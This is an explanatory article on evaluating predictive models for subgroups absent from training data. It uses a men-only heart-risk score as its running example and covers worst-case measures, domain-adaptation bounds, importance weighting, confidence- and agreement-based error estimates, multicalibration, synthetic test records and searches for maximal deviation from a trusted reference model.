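# Testing a model on groups missing from its training data: worst-case behaviour and subgroup reporting

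## What it means for a group to be missing, and what worst case means

Doctors and banks use predictive models to estimate, for example, whether a person will have a heart attack in the next ten years or repay a loan. To build a model, a developer collects training data, which are records of people and what later happened to them, and fits a rule that turns a person's details into an estimate. The rule will return an estimate for anyone whose details are in the right format, including kinds of people missing from the training data. Testers can reach different answers about how wrong the model can be for these people, because they differ in what they have to work with and in what they mean by the worst case.

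One example is a German heart-risk score derived from the Prospective Cardiovascular Münster study (PROCAM), which followed 5,389 men aged 35 to 65 for ten years and recorded 325 major coronary events. The American College of Cardiology's *Simple Scoring Scheme for Calculating the Risk of Acute Coronary Events* (2010) lists women among the exclusions. The score has eight inputs: age, two kinds of cholesterol, triglycerides (a blood fat), blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and family history. Among the men, estimated and observed risk agreed very well.

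Now suppose a clinic wants to use this score for its female patients. It can calculate the score for them because sex is not one of the eight inputs. A woman of 52 gets the same score as a man of 52 with the same results, and her score looks just as precise as his.

The PROCAM investigators later included women. R3i's *PROCAM* (2010), a summary of their 2007 update, describes the old score's applicability to women as limited. It reports 462 major coronary events among 18,460 men (about 2.5%) and 49 among 8,515 women (about 0.6%). A score fitted to men may well overstate women's risk, though these raw rates cannot show by how much, since the women may also have smoked less or been younger. Differences other than sex matter too. The review *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* advises against using the score outside Germany, because nobody has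 validated it in other populations.

This problem is generally called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it over inputs and outcomes together, so a shift can happen in two ways. The inputs can change. For example, a record that mentions pregnancy lies outside the support of a male population, which is the set of inputs that can occur in that population, however rarely. Or the inputs can stay the same while the outcomes that go with them change, which a test that examines only inputs will miss. The clinic should worry about this second kind of shift if women have fewer heart attacks than men with the same eight values.

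### Absent groups and underrepresented groups

A subgroup is any part of a population picked out by attributes, such as women aged 65 and over. A group is absent if the training data has no records of it, and underrepresented if there are some, but few compared with the group's share of the people the model will serve. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in terms of probability. It uses "attribute imbalance" for cases where an attribute is much less probable than others in training, and "attribute generalization" for cases where an attribute has zero probability in training but not in use.

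The zero matters because of how developers usually repair an imbalance. Given fifty women among thousands of men, a developer can count each woman ten times over, and the fifty then pull on the model like five hundred. No weight does anything for a group of size zero. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, covering 20 training methods and 12 datasets, and their results fit this. Rebalancing the last stage of a model clearly raised accuracy in the worst-served group when some outcomes were rare in the training data. When an attribute was missing altogether, it slightly lowered it. (The datasets with missing attributes were all collections of images, so this is indirect evidence about patients.)

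A model can do poorly on a group that has records in its training data and do well on a group that has none, so its performance on a group has to be tested rather than inferred from the group's share of the data. The review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* describes a model for predicting acute kidney injury that was trained on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The cohort was 93.6% male but still included roughly 45,000 women, five times as many as in the PROCAM update, and models trained on it did worse in women. In contrast, *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (KDIGO is the body behind the standard diagnostic criteria) examined how well two models transferred from male to female patients and vice versa, and found no problem after correcting for how common kidney injury was in each group.

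Sometimes a tester cannot tell whether a group is missing. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined six open collections of heart ultrasound scans and found no consideration of gender-diverse patients, a term that covers transgender and intersex people. The collections that described their patients recorded sex as male, female or unspecified. Some transgender patients' scans may well be included, and a model may have learned from them, but without a field identifying these patients, nobody can count them or calculate an error rate for them.

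### What the tester has from the absent group

What a test can establish depends mostly on the data the tester has. Yu and colleagues classify work on testing under distribution shift by that criterion, and their categories closely fit the clinic's problem.

Suppose the clinic has old files on 600 women and knows which of them went on to have a heart attack. These are labelled records, meaning that each includes the true outcome the model is meant to predict. The clinic can measure error directly by running the score on these files and comparing its estimates with what happened. Medical researchers call this external validation. Romanens, Szucs and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement of PROCAM and SCORE to assess cardiovascular risk*, say that every risk score needs it in each new population, but concede that it is difficult to obtain.

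They also separate two things that such a comparison can check: calibration, or whether the estimated risks match the real ones, and discrimination, or whether the score distinguishes future patients from people who will stay well. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a woman who later had a heart attack) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if it gave every woman double her true risk, it would be badly calibrated, but the ranking and therefore the AUC would be unaffected.

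Labelled records help only if there are enough of them. In one of the ultrasound collections that Feeney and colleagues studied, each test set contained four or five scans from Black patients, and the uncertainty interval for a model's accuracy on those patients ran from 0 to 100%.

Perhaps more often, the clinic has this year's blood results for its 600 women but no outcomes, because those won't be known for ten years. With unlabelled records, the tester can only estimate the model's error indirectly. Yu and colleagues list several clues that researchers use, including how confident the model's outputs are, how far the new records differ from the training data, and whether separately trained models agree. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) is part of this work and does not change how the model is trained. Every such estimate depends on an assumption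 about how outcomes relate to inputs, because the 600 women could have twice as many heart attacks as the score implies, or half as many, with the same blood results this year.

Finally, the clinic may have no women's records, only a description of what such records could contain, with plausible ranges for cholesterol and blood pressure and the combinations that cannot occur. The tester can still compute the model's output for any input that fits this description, but has nothing to compare it with. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) therefore use a reference model, a second model that people already trust as safe, and search for the input on which the two models differ most. One of their examples is a model trained on males and meant for an unseen population of females.

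### Three meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" turns up in all of this work, and it does not always mean the same thing.

In much of the literature it means the worst of a list of named groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy across the groups represented in the test data. The attraction of this number is that it holds up when the proportions change. If group $g$ has average loss $L_g$ (loss being any numerical penalty for a wrong prediction) and makes up a share $\beta_g$ of the people the model meets, then

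$$\sum_g \beta_g L_g \le \max_g L_g$$

whatever the shares are, because an average cannot exceed the largest thing in it. A clinic whose patients turn out to be 90% older women is therefore covered. A group that nobody put on the list is not.

Lists of groups also miss combinations of them. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show this with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied far more across combinations of age and race than separate breakdowns by age and by race suggested. Instead of listing groups, the researchers set a minimum share of the data, such as 5%, and look for the highest average loss over any subpopulation at least that large. But a group with no records in the data falls below any minimum share, so a tester who wants to know how a model performs on women still needs labelled records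 from women.

Wei and colleagues use "worst case" more strictly, to mean the single worst input. They search a certification set, which is meant to contain every input the model might conceivably meet, however unlikely. A body temperature of 27°C belongs in the set because a severely hypothermic patient is possible, though improbable.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose we know the true ten-year risk for each of 1,000 women, and call the absolute difference between a woman's true risk and the model's estimate her gap, in percentage points. Half of the women are 55 or over, and each of them has a gap of 3. Of the 500 younger women, 450 have a gap of 1, and the other 50, who have diabetes, have a gap of 11. The average gap among the younger women is therefore (450 × 1 + 50 × 11) / 500 = 2. Suppose also that for one possible record, which belongs to none of the 1,000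 women, the model estimates a risk of 71% when the true risk would be 9%.

| Worst case over | Where it falls | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two named age groups | The 500 women aged 55 and over | 3 |
| Any subpopulation of at least 10% | The 50 younger women with diabetes, plus any 50 older women | 7 |
| Any subpopulation of at least 5% | The 50 younger women with diabetes | 11 |
| Any possible input | A woman of 38 with extremely high triglycerides | 62 |

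Every row describes the same model. A clinic that tolerates a gap of 5 points would approve it based on the top row and reject it based on any other. The age breakdown is also misleading, because results look worse for the older women while the patients with the real problem are in the group that looks better.

The strictest row is not necessarily the right one. The woman with the 62-point gap may never walk into the clinic, whereas one in twenty of its patients has a gap of 11 points. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be more conservative than necessary. They accept this because they think harmful outputs often arise where nothing in the data pointed to them, and a measure weighted by frequency in the data tends to miss those cases. This seems a strong reason when the group is absent and there are no frequencies to weight by, but a much weaker one for a clinic with a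 few thousand labelled records from women.

### Why deviation is not error

The bottom row of the table is also somewhat unrealistic, because it uses a woman's true risk, which a tester without outcomes could not know. In practice, a search over possible inputs measures deviation, the distance between the outputs of the assessed model and the reference model on the same input. Error is the distance between the assessed model's output and the truth, and deviation can be larger or smaller than error.

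Suppose a woman's true risk is 5%, the trusted old score puts it at 15%, and the new model puts it at 6%. The deviation is 9 points, but the new model's error is only 1 point. The deviation is large because the old score is wrong. Wei and colleagues describe something similar with US mortgage applications. Their reference model was a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the applicant's debt above 52% of income?) and gives the same prediction to everybody who ends up in the same group, called a leaf. Every possible applicant falls into exactly one leaf, so the leaves divide a population into subgroups much as age bands do. In one leaf, the tree gave every applicant a 65% chance of approval. A newer model gave different applicants in that leaf different chances, and the largest deviations came where income was low and the loan was large relative to the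 property's value. Wei and colleagues suggest that a lending expert might well decide the newer model was right to differ. They therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate further, and do not recommend choosing models by how small their deviation is.

The opposite case is more worrying for an absent group. If both models give the woman 15%, the deviation is zero but the error is still 10 points. This could easily happen if the trusted score also came from men's records, as the original PROCAM score did. The two models would then make the same mistake about women, and no search for disagreement between them would find it.

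## What can be inferred about a group without labelled records from it

More records from men won't expose a mistake that two models share about women. For example, rule A predicts a heart attack for anybody with a high risk score, while rule B makes the same prediction as A for men and the opposite prediction for women. Because the rules agree on every possible man, no number of men's records could show which one is right about women, where they always disagree.

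Suppose a clinic applies a model to 600 women. For each woman, the model's answer matches exactly one of the two rules. If it is right about 450 women when rule A is true, it is right about the other 150 when rule B is true. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, so under at least one of them it gets half or more of the women wrong. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) use this idea to prove that, however many labelled records a learning method has from one population and unlabelled records from another, there are cases in which it has at least an even chance of being wrong about half or more of the second population.

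Rule B is medically absurd, since nobody thinks that a high score protects women, but we can exclude it only with knowledge from outside the records. Milder alternatives are harder to exclude. Women might have half the risk of men with the same values, or diabetes might matter more for them, and men's records contain no evidence about either possibility.

### A sex column that never varies

The rule a developer ends up with depends partly on the type of model. Suppose the training data has a column for sex, coded 0 for men and 1 for women, and every entry is 0.

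A decision tree splits its training records on whichever question best separates the people who had heart attacks from those who didn't. If all the records are from men, "Is the patient female?" sends every record down the same branch, so the tree never uses that question. A woman therefore gets the same prediction as a man whose other values match hers.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on sex multiplies 0 in every record, so it can take any value without changing a single prediction. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, and the penalty is smallest at zero, so that is where the weight stays. (If the coding were the other way round, the column would duplicate the model's constant term. As long as the penalty applies to the weight and not to the constant, the weight on sex still ends up at zero.)

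Training changes each first-layer weight of a neural network in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the network is trained only on men, and sex is coded as 0 for men and 1 for women, the weights on sex keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. These weights affect predictions only for women, so two networks that differ only in their starting weights could agree closely on men but give the same woman risks of 6% and 14%, with no evidence about women to support either figure.

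Deleting the column removes this randomness, but the network then treats a woman as it would a man with the same values. Measuring the resulting harm requires labelled records from women, or experiments that deliberately leave one sex out of training.

### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

The error on women does have a limit if the tester is willing to assume something about how the two populations relate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive one for models that give yes-or-no answers:

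$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is the model and $H$ is the family of models the developer chose it from, such as all linear models. $S$ is the source population (men), $T$ is the target population (women), $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of their inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of people for whom the model is wrong. When the distance $d$ is estimated from samples, the bound has another term that shrinks as the samples grow.

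The first term on the right is the error on men, which the clinic can measure on men's records that it kept out of training.

The second is half the distance between the populations. Any two models in the family disagree with each other on some share of men and some share of women. The distance is twice the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of models. This definition doesn't involve outcomes, so unlabelled records are enough to estimate the distance. In practice, a tester mixes the men's and women's records and trains a classifier to separate them. If the classifier barely beats guessing, the distance is probably small. This isn't certain because the procedure gives only a lower bound on the distance, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, and finding the best separating classifier is computationally intractable for linear models.

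The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of errors on men and on women that any single model in the family achieves.

The proof compares the assessed model with this best joint model, $h^*$. The assessed model's error on women can't exceed the error of $h^*$ on women plus the share of women on whom the two models disagree. That share differs from the share of men on whom they disagree by at most half the distance. The models can disagree about a man only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share for men is at most the sum of their errors on men. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

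In an invented example, if the error on men is 8%, the half-distance is 12 points and $\lambda$ is 5 points, the error on women is at most 25%. If $\lambda$ is 45 points instead, the limit is 65%, which is too high to be useful. The clinic cannot tell which case applies, because $\lambda$ includes an error rate on women that it cannot estimate without labelled records from them. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough labelled target records to estimate $\lambda$ would not need to borrow a model from another population.

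In their experiments, they treat $\lambda$ as negligible. The task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources. One model could plausibly do well on all of them, because people praise kettles and novels in many of the same words. It is much less obvious that a single rule could fit men's and women's heart attacks equally well. In the review experiments, more distant products did lead to higher error, but the distances for books and DVDs were still too large for the bound to give a meaningful number.

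Including sex as an input can reduce $\lambda$ but increase the distance. Suppose the family contains the rule "no for everybody" and the rule "yes for women, no for men". These rules agree about every man and disagree about every woman, so the half-distance is 100 points and the bound rules out no error rate. Leaving sex out can make the distance small. But if women have fewer heart attacks than men with the same values for the other inputs, no rule that ignores sex fits both populations well. $\lambda$ then grows, and unlabelled records can't reveal this as they can a large distance.

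### Reweighting men to resemble women

A common way to avoid $\lambda$ is to assume covariate shift. This means the inputs may be distributed differently in the two populations, but people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both. Under this assumption, a 60-year-old man has the same risk as a 60-year-old woman with the same test results.

If that is true, the clinic can estimate women's error from men's records by counting some men more than others, a method called importance weighting. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's average loss among people with inputs $x$, and let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the shares of men and women with those inputs. Then the average loss among women is

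$$\sum_x p_T(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over men, each weighted by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. It requires $p_S(x)$ to be above zero wherever $p_T(x)$ is, so any value of $x$ that can occur among women must also be possible among men.

An invented example shows both the method and its failure.

| Patients | Share of men | Share of women | Weight | Error measured on men |
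|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55, not pregnant | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 5% |
| 55 and over | 20% | 60% | 3 | 15% |
| Pregnant | 0% | 10% | 0.10 / 0 | None available |

The model's average error among men is 7%. Weighting the men to match the women gives 0.30 × 5 + 0.60 × 15 = 10.5 percentage points of error, but the weighted men represent only 90% of the women. The other 10% are pregnant, and the error on them could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the error on all women is between 10.5% and 20.5%. Software that rescales the weights to add up to one would report 11.7% without indicating that pregnant women were left out.

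If sex is one of the inputs, every woman belongs in the bottom row and the range is 0 to 100%. Covariate shift then holds automatically, because no set of inputs occurs in both populations, but it doesn't help. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this in the impossibility paper with points along a line. The odd-numbered points belong to the source and all have the outcome "no", while the even-numbered points belong to the target and all have the outcome "yes". The assumption holds and the two sets of points are almost indistinguishable in position, yet the simple cut-off rule that is perfect on the source is wrong about almost all of the target.

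If sex is left out of the inputs, the supports may overlap enough for the weights to exist, but covariate shift then becomes a substantive medical claim that could be false. One alternative is label shift, where the outcome may be rarer in one population but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in both. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men have heart attacks, and that a blood test was high for 80 of those 100, for 360 of the other 900, and for 42% of women. Under covariate shift, women's risk is the men's risk at each test result, averaged over the women's results, which is 9.7%. Under label shift, it is the rate $\pi$ that solves $0.8\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) = 0.42$, which is 5%. Both estimates fit all the clinic's records, although one is almost twice the other.

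In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless the tester knows something further about the model, unlabelled records identify its accuracy on the target group only if the assumptions also determine how outcomes depend on inputs in that group. Without such further knowledge, identifying the model's accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor. A method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

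The same ambiguity arises when developers use the weights to retrain a model. Ben-David and colleagues construct two cases with the same labelled source records and unlabelled target records. The cases differ only in the target's outcomes, which the developer doesn't have. Reweighting reduces the error on the target from 100% to nearly zero in one case and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

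### Estimating error from a model's confidence

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses the confidence that many models output with each answer, since these models tend to be wrong more often when their confidence is low.

The tester runs the model on labelled men's records that were not in the training data. Suppose the model is wrong about 100 out of 1,000. The tester then finds the confidence threshold that puts exactly 100 of the men's predictions below it, say 71%. These need not be the 100 predictions that were wrong. Next, the tester runs the model on the 600 unlabelled women's records and counts the predictions with confidence below 71%. If there are 90, the estimated error rate is 90/600, or 15%. This assumes that the threshold that gives the right count for men also gives the right count for women, which the tester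 cannot confirm from the women's unlabelled records.

The threshold worked well on new data in many tests. On standard collections of images and text that researchers had altered or gathered in a new way, the estimated accuracy was typically within 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points of the true accuracy. The most relevant tests for an absent group used four image collections called BREEDS, in which a model might learn the category "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for the threshold and two rival methods, one that reweights records by the model's confidence and one that counts disagreements between two models.

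| Image collection | Kinds in the target images | ATC | Reweighting | Two-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Seen in training | 4.2 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Entity-13 | New | 6.6 | 22.0 | 20.6 |
| Entity-30 | Seen in training | 7.6 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| Entity-30 | New | 10.6 | 26.9 | 23.2 |
| Living-17 | Seen in training | 4.2 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Living-17 | New | 11.4 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | Seen in training | 10.3 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
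| Nonliving-26 | New | 18.3 | 31.5 | 29.6 |

Every method did worse on new kinds, in every collection. ATC was still the best, but its estimates were off by 7 to 18 points on average, which makes them a poor basis for approving a model. Garg and colleagues also tried correcting another method's estimates using labelled examples of other shifts, such as blurring, but the correction did not carry over well to new kinds. Even with it, that method generally did no better than uncorrected ATC.

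ATC is also less useful for heart-risk scores because it estimates accuracy (the share of predictions that are correct), which is not very informative when the outcome is rare. At the event rate for women in the PROCAM update, a model that predicted no event for any woman would be about 99.4% accurate.

### Estimating error from agreement between models

Another clue is how often separately trained models agree. According to Yu and colleagues, if a developer trains the same kind of network twice on the same data and changes only the random starting weights or the order of the records, the two networks will agree on a share of new records roughly equal to the accuracy of each. This holds for records from the training population, and the disagreement method in the table assumes that it also holds for the target.

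*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) makes a weaker assumption. The tester trains a collection of networks and, for each pair, plots how often the two agree on women against how often they agree on men. Measuring agreement requires no outcomes. If the points fall on a straight line, the tester uses its slope and intercept to estimate accuracy on women from accuracy on men. With a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.05, for example, a network that is 90% accurate on men would be about 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.05 = 76% accurate on women.

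This works only if accuracy follows the same line as agreement. The paper reports that it did across an extensive range of networks and datasets, and that the method beat earlier ones, but it explicitly does not claim that the pattern is universal, and other work has found exceptions. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names two datasets, Camelyon-WILDS (medical images) and SearchQA (questions and answers), in which accuracy does not follow a line. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) found that even in a simple theoretical setting, the lines for disagreement and error can have the same slope but different intercepts. In that case, a tester who checked only that agreement was linear would be wrong by a constant amount and have no way to notice.

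The constant sex column looks like an especially bad case for these methods. If networks retain random weights on sex, how much they disagree about women depends on how the developer set the starting weights, and would match their error on women only by coincidence. Decision trees all ignore the column, so they may agree almost perfectly about women and still all be wrong.

### Multicalibrated predictors

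A different approach is to prepare one model in advance so that its average predictions remain right in many populations. A model that is well calibrated overall can still be too high for one subgroup and too low for another. Multicalibration requires estimated and real risks to match in a large collection of subgroups at once. Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), use a version that requires, for every function $c$ in a chosen collection,

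$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[c(x)\,(y - p(x))\big]\,\right| \le \alpha$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $p(x)$ is the prediction and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. If $c(x)$ is 1 for smokers over 60 and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits how far the predictions can be off, on average, for smokers over 60. An algorithm called MCBoost searches the labelled source records for a function that violates the condition, adjusts the predictions to repair it, and repeats until it finds no more violations.

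The function $c$ can be a weight as well as a yes-or-no description, including the importance weight that makes the source population resemble some target. For that choice of $c$, the condition means that the average prediction in the target is close to the average outcome there. A model that satisfies the condition for a wide range of weights can therefore be used to estimate the average outcome in a wide range of targets, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which one will come up. Kim and colleagues prove that such a model's error in estimating a target's average outcome exceeds the error of ordinary importance weighting by at most $\alpha$ plus a term for how badly the collection of weights fits the actual shift. They call this universal adaptability. Like importance weighting, the guarantee assumes that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in both populations.

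One study tested multicalibration on fifteen-year death rates, using 20,050 adults from one US health survey to predict rates among 19,738 adults in another. The first survey had deliberately different proportions of age and ethnic groups, and 27.7% of its participants died, compared with 17.6% in the second. For women, carrying over the first survey's rate gave an error of 8.6 percentage points. Importance weighting fitted to women reduced the error to 4.0 points, an ordinary machine-learning model to 2.4, and the same model after multicalibration to 0.9. The multicalibrated model did worse for the youngest adults, aged 18 to 24, of whom 2.2% died. Its estimate was off by 1.8 points, while a general importance weighting was almost exactly right.

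Kim and colleagues also artificially exaggerated the differences between two political surveys to see when the method fails. Ordinary importance weighting stayed nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied a lot from sample to sample. Trimming the largest weights reduced that variation but made the errors larger. The multicalibrated models did well when their collection of functions suited the shift, but one that used decision trees to look for violations had considerable error when the shift followed a smooth formula.

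None of this covers an absent group, because women made up 53% of the first health survey's participants. If the participants had all been men, a function that picks out women would equal 0 for every record, so the left-hand side of the condition would be 0. Any predictions for women would then satisfy the condition, as with the constant column. The method also estimates average outcomes, so a clinic could use it to detect that another model's average estimate for women looks too high, but not to identify which women that model is wrong about.

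Later work extends the guarantee without removing this limit. *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (2024) adapts the guarantee to studies in which some people drop out before their outcome is known, and reports results competitive with importance weighting across subpopulations. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) restates the guarantee in terms of the density ratio between target and source, which is the importance weight and doesn't exist for people outside the source's support.

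### Recent tests on demographic groups

Most of the evidence on ATC and agreement comes from images and text, but estimates of this kind have also shown encouraging results for groups defined by sex, race or age. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines the scores of several models with a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones. On MIMIC-IV, a large set of US hospital records, this method reduced the error in estimated performance by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labelled records alone.

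The method still uses labelled records to estimate how scores relate to outcomes, and then applies this relation to the scores in each group. If a score that means a 12% risk for men means 6% for women, and all the labelled records are from men, the method will presumably assign a 12% risk to women with that score.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) instead allows each group's outcome rate to change and estimates the new rate from unlabelled records, using label-shift methods like the blood-test calculation above. Under its assumption, the fairness measure equalised odds (equal error rates across groups among people with the same outcome) needs no correction. Predictive parity, which means that a positive prediction is equally reliable in every group, can change and is much harder to correct without labelled target records. Because the method treats each group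 separately, it would first need labelled records of women from some source.

A tester who has labels for some groups can check how well importance weighting would have worked for them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reweights a model's results in the whole population to match a subgroup's inputs, outcomes or scores, and compares them with the subgroup's actual results. A difference near zero after matching on inputs would mean that weighting could have predicted how the model did in that subgroup. Similar results for other groups might make the assumption behind weighting more believable for women, but they can't replace the check on women. Even the basic group measures need labels. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), the usual estimate of the share of true cases that a model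 catches in a group divides by the number of labelled true cases in that group, so the estimate is undefined when there are no labelled women.

### Synthetic test records

If real records are scarce, a tester might generate synthetic ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for tabular data called 3S. The tester trains a generator, a neural network that learns to produce realistic records with outcomes, on the real test set. The tester then generates many records of a particular kind, such as young women, and runs the assessed model on them to estimate its performance. Repeating this with several generators that start from different random weights gives an interval around the estimate.

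Synthetic records can help even though the generator has no information beyond the test set. When the test set contains only a handful of young women, error measured on them directly is very noisy. The generator can fill in the gaps using patterns that hold across the whole test set, such as how age relates to blood pressure. Van Breugel and colleagues tried this on five medical and financial datasets and checked the estimates against large sets of held-back real records. For subgroups defined by two attributes, the average error in estimating performance was 11.9 for the synthetic records and 20.3 for the real test set alone. With five or ten generators, the intervals were also narrower than those of existing methods and contained the true value more often.

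They also used 3S to predict how models built on US cancer patients would perform on British ones. The tester knows the British distribution of a few attributes, such as age, and the generator fills in the rest of each record, including the outcome, from patterns in the American data. The estimated accuracy was off by 0.023 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the American results unchanged gave an error of 0.258, and ATC did little better, at 0.249, even though it used the full unlabelled British records. The researchers think that ATC and similar methods suit neural networks but work poorly with the other kinds of model often used on tabular data. Clinics have good reason to be cautious about these methods, since their data are mostly tables.

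The success of 3S in this experiment depends on the American pattern holding in Britain. The method assumes that once the known attributes are fixed, the rest of the record follows the same distribution in the new population as in the old one. This assumption evidently worked for two populations of cancer patients. If the test set contained only men and the new population were women, the known attribute would be sex, and the generator would need data on how blood pressure, cholesterol and heart attacks are distributed among women, which the test set lacks.

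3S learns from the test set, so it can still be used for a group that is absent from the assessed model's training data if the test set includes labelled records from that group, although van Breugel and colleagues warn that it may fail when there are only a handful. If the test set has no women either, many generators would have no way to accept a request for women. Like any other neural network, a generator that did accept the request could learn nothing about sex from a column that never varies, and it would return records of men with random alterations. A clinic could generate 100,000 of these records and calculate a precise error from them, but it would not be the model's error on women.

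## Finding the input where a model departs furthest from a trusted one

A tester who has no women's records can still search every record a woman could have, looking for the one on which the model differs most from its reference model.

An invented example will serve for this search. A hospital has a model, trained only on men, that estimates the risk $p$ of a serious complication after an operation. It uses the patient's age in years and haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) in grams per decilitre. The model first calculates the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk:

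$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + 0.04\,(\text{age} - 60) + 0.8\,(14 - \text{haemoglobin})$$

One gram less haemoglobin therefore raises the estimate as much as twenty more years of age. This may be right for men, in whom 12.5 is low, but women normally have less haemoglobin, and 12.5 is unremarkable for them.

The hospital's surgeons trust an older rule, which puts the risk at 0.05 for patients under 65 and 0.15 for everybody else. Patients are between 40 and 80 years old. Haemoglobin runs from 13 to 17 in men and from 11 to 16 in women. The model and the rule differ most on these patients:

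| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 65 | 80 |
| Haemoglobin | 17 | 11 |
| Model's estimate | 0.005 | 0.550 |
| Trusted rule | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Deviation | 0.145 | 0.400 |

The largest deviation among men is an estimate lower than the rule's, and no man within these ranges gets an estimate above 0.20. If the hospital tested the model only on men, it would have no reason to expect an estimate of 0.55 for anybody.

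Wei and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\max_{x \in C} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the assessed model, $f_0$ is the reference model, $D$ is the deviation function and $C$ is the certification set. Both models are already finished, and the search changes neither of them. The solution has two parts, the size of the largest deviation and the input where it occurs. Wei and colleagues consider the input as useful as the number, because an expert can look at it and judge which model is more believable there.

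Their example of a model trained on males and meant for females shows that $C$ can be wider than the training data, but none of their experiments tests this case. The experiments used mortgage applications with all the demographic columns removed, a census income dataset that includes both sexes, and Lending Club loans described by their terms and the borrowers' finances.

### Measuring the deviation

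Two models that answer only yes or no can only agree or disagree on an input. Wei and colleagues therefore compare the scores behind the answers. In their experiments, $D$ is the absolute difference between the two models' predicted probabilities.

Measuring deviation as a difference in probability suits common outcomes better than rare ones. A change from 0.001 to 0.010 and a change from 0.500 to 0.509 are both deviations of 0.009, but the first makes the estimate ten times larger. On the log-odds scale, the deviations are about 2.3 and 0.04. A hospital that cares about rare complications might prefer that scale, and the search could then end at a different patient.

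For most of Wei and colleagues' methods, the deviation $D$ only has to be zero when the outputs are equal and never shrink as they move further apart. They suggest that treating the two models symmetrically may also be desirable, so as not to favour either. But a hospital that fears missed complications more than false alarms could count underestimates double and still meet both requirements. If a model can decline to answer and refer the patient to a doctor, the tester can give that response a fixed, intermediate deviation.

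### Choosing a reference model

The simplest reference model predicts a constant, such as the average risk. Wei and colleagues describe three kinds of more detailed reference. The first is a model already established in the field, such as the FICO credit score or CHADS₂, a short points system for stroke risk. Practitioners have used these for decades and know how they behave. The second is a simple model that a developer fits to data and experts then check. Process engineers in semiconductor factories, for instance, accept a decision tree only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it relies on make sense for the process. The third is a complicated model with a long record of testing and use, such as the current version of an online shop's recommendation system. The shop compares the new version with it before switching.

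All of these are reasons to trust a reference on the people it has already served, but they give little reason to trust it on an absent group. Suppose the hospital replaces the surgeons' rule with an established risk score that also came from men's records. The score has the same formula as the model, except that 0.7 replaces 0.8. For the woman of 80 with a haemoglobin of 11, the score gives 0.475 and the model 0.550. The largest deviation anywhere in the women's ranges is now about 0.075 instead of 0.400. If her true risk is 0.15, the model's error is still 0.40, but the search no longer finds a large deviation.

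Medical regulation can produce the same situation. According to Wei and colleagues, a developer who changes an approved medical device that uses a model needs either a new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration or evidence that the revised model is substantially equivalent to the approved one. They suggest that a small maximum deviation could be part of this evidence. One of the changes they list is using an adult device for children. If nobody has tested the approved model on children, a small deviation shows only that the two models give similar outputs for them.

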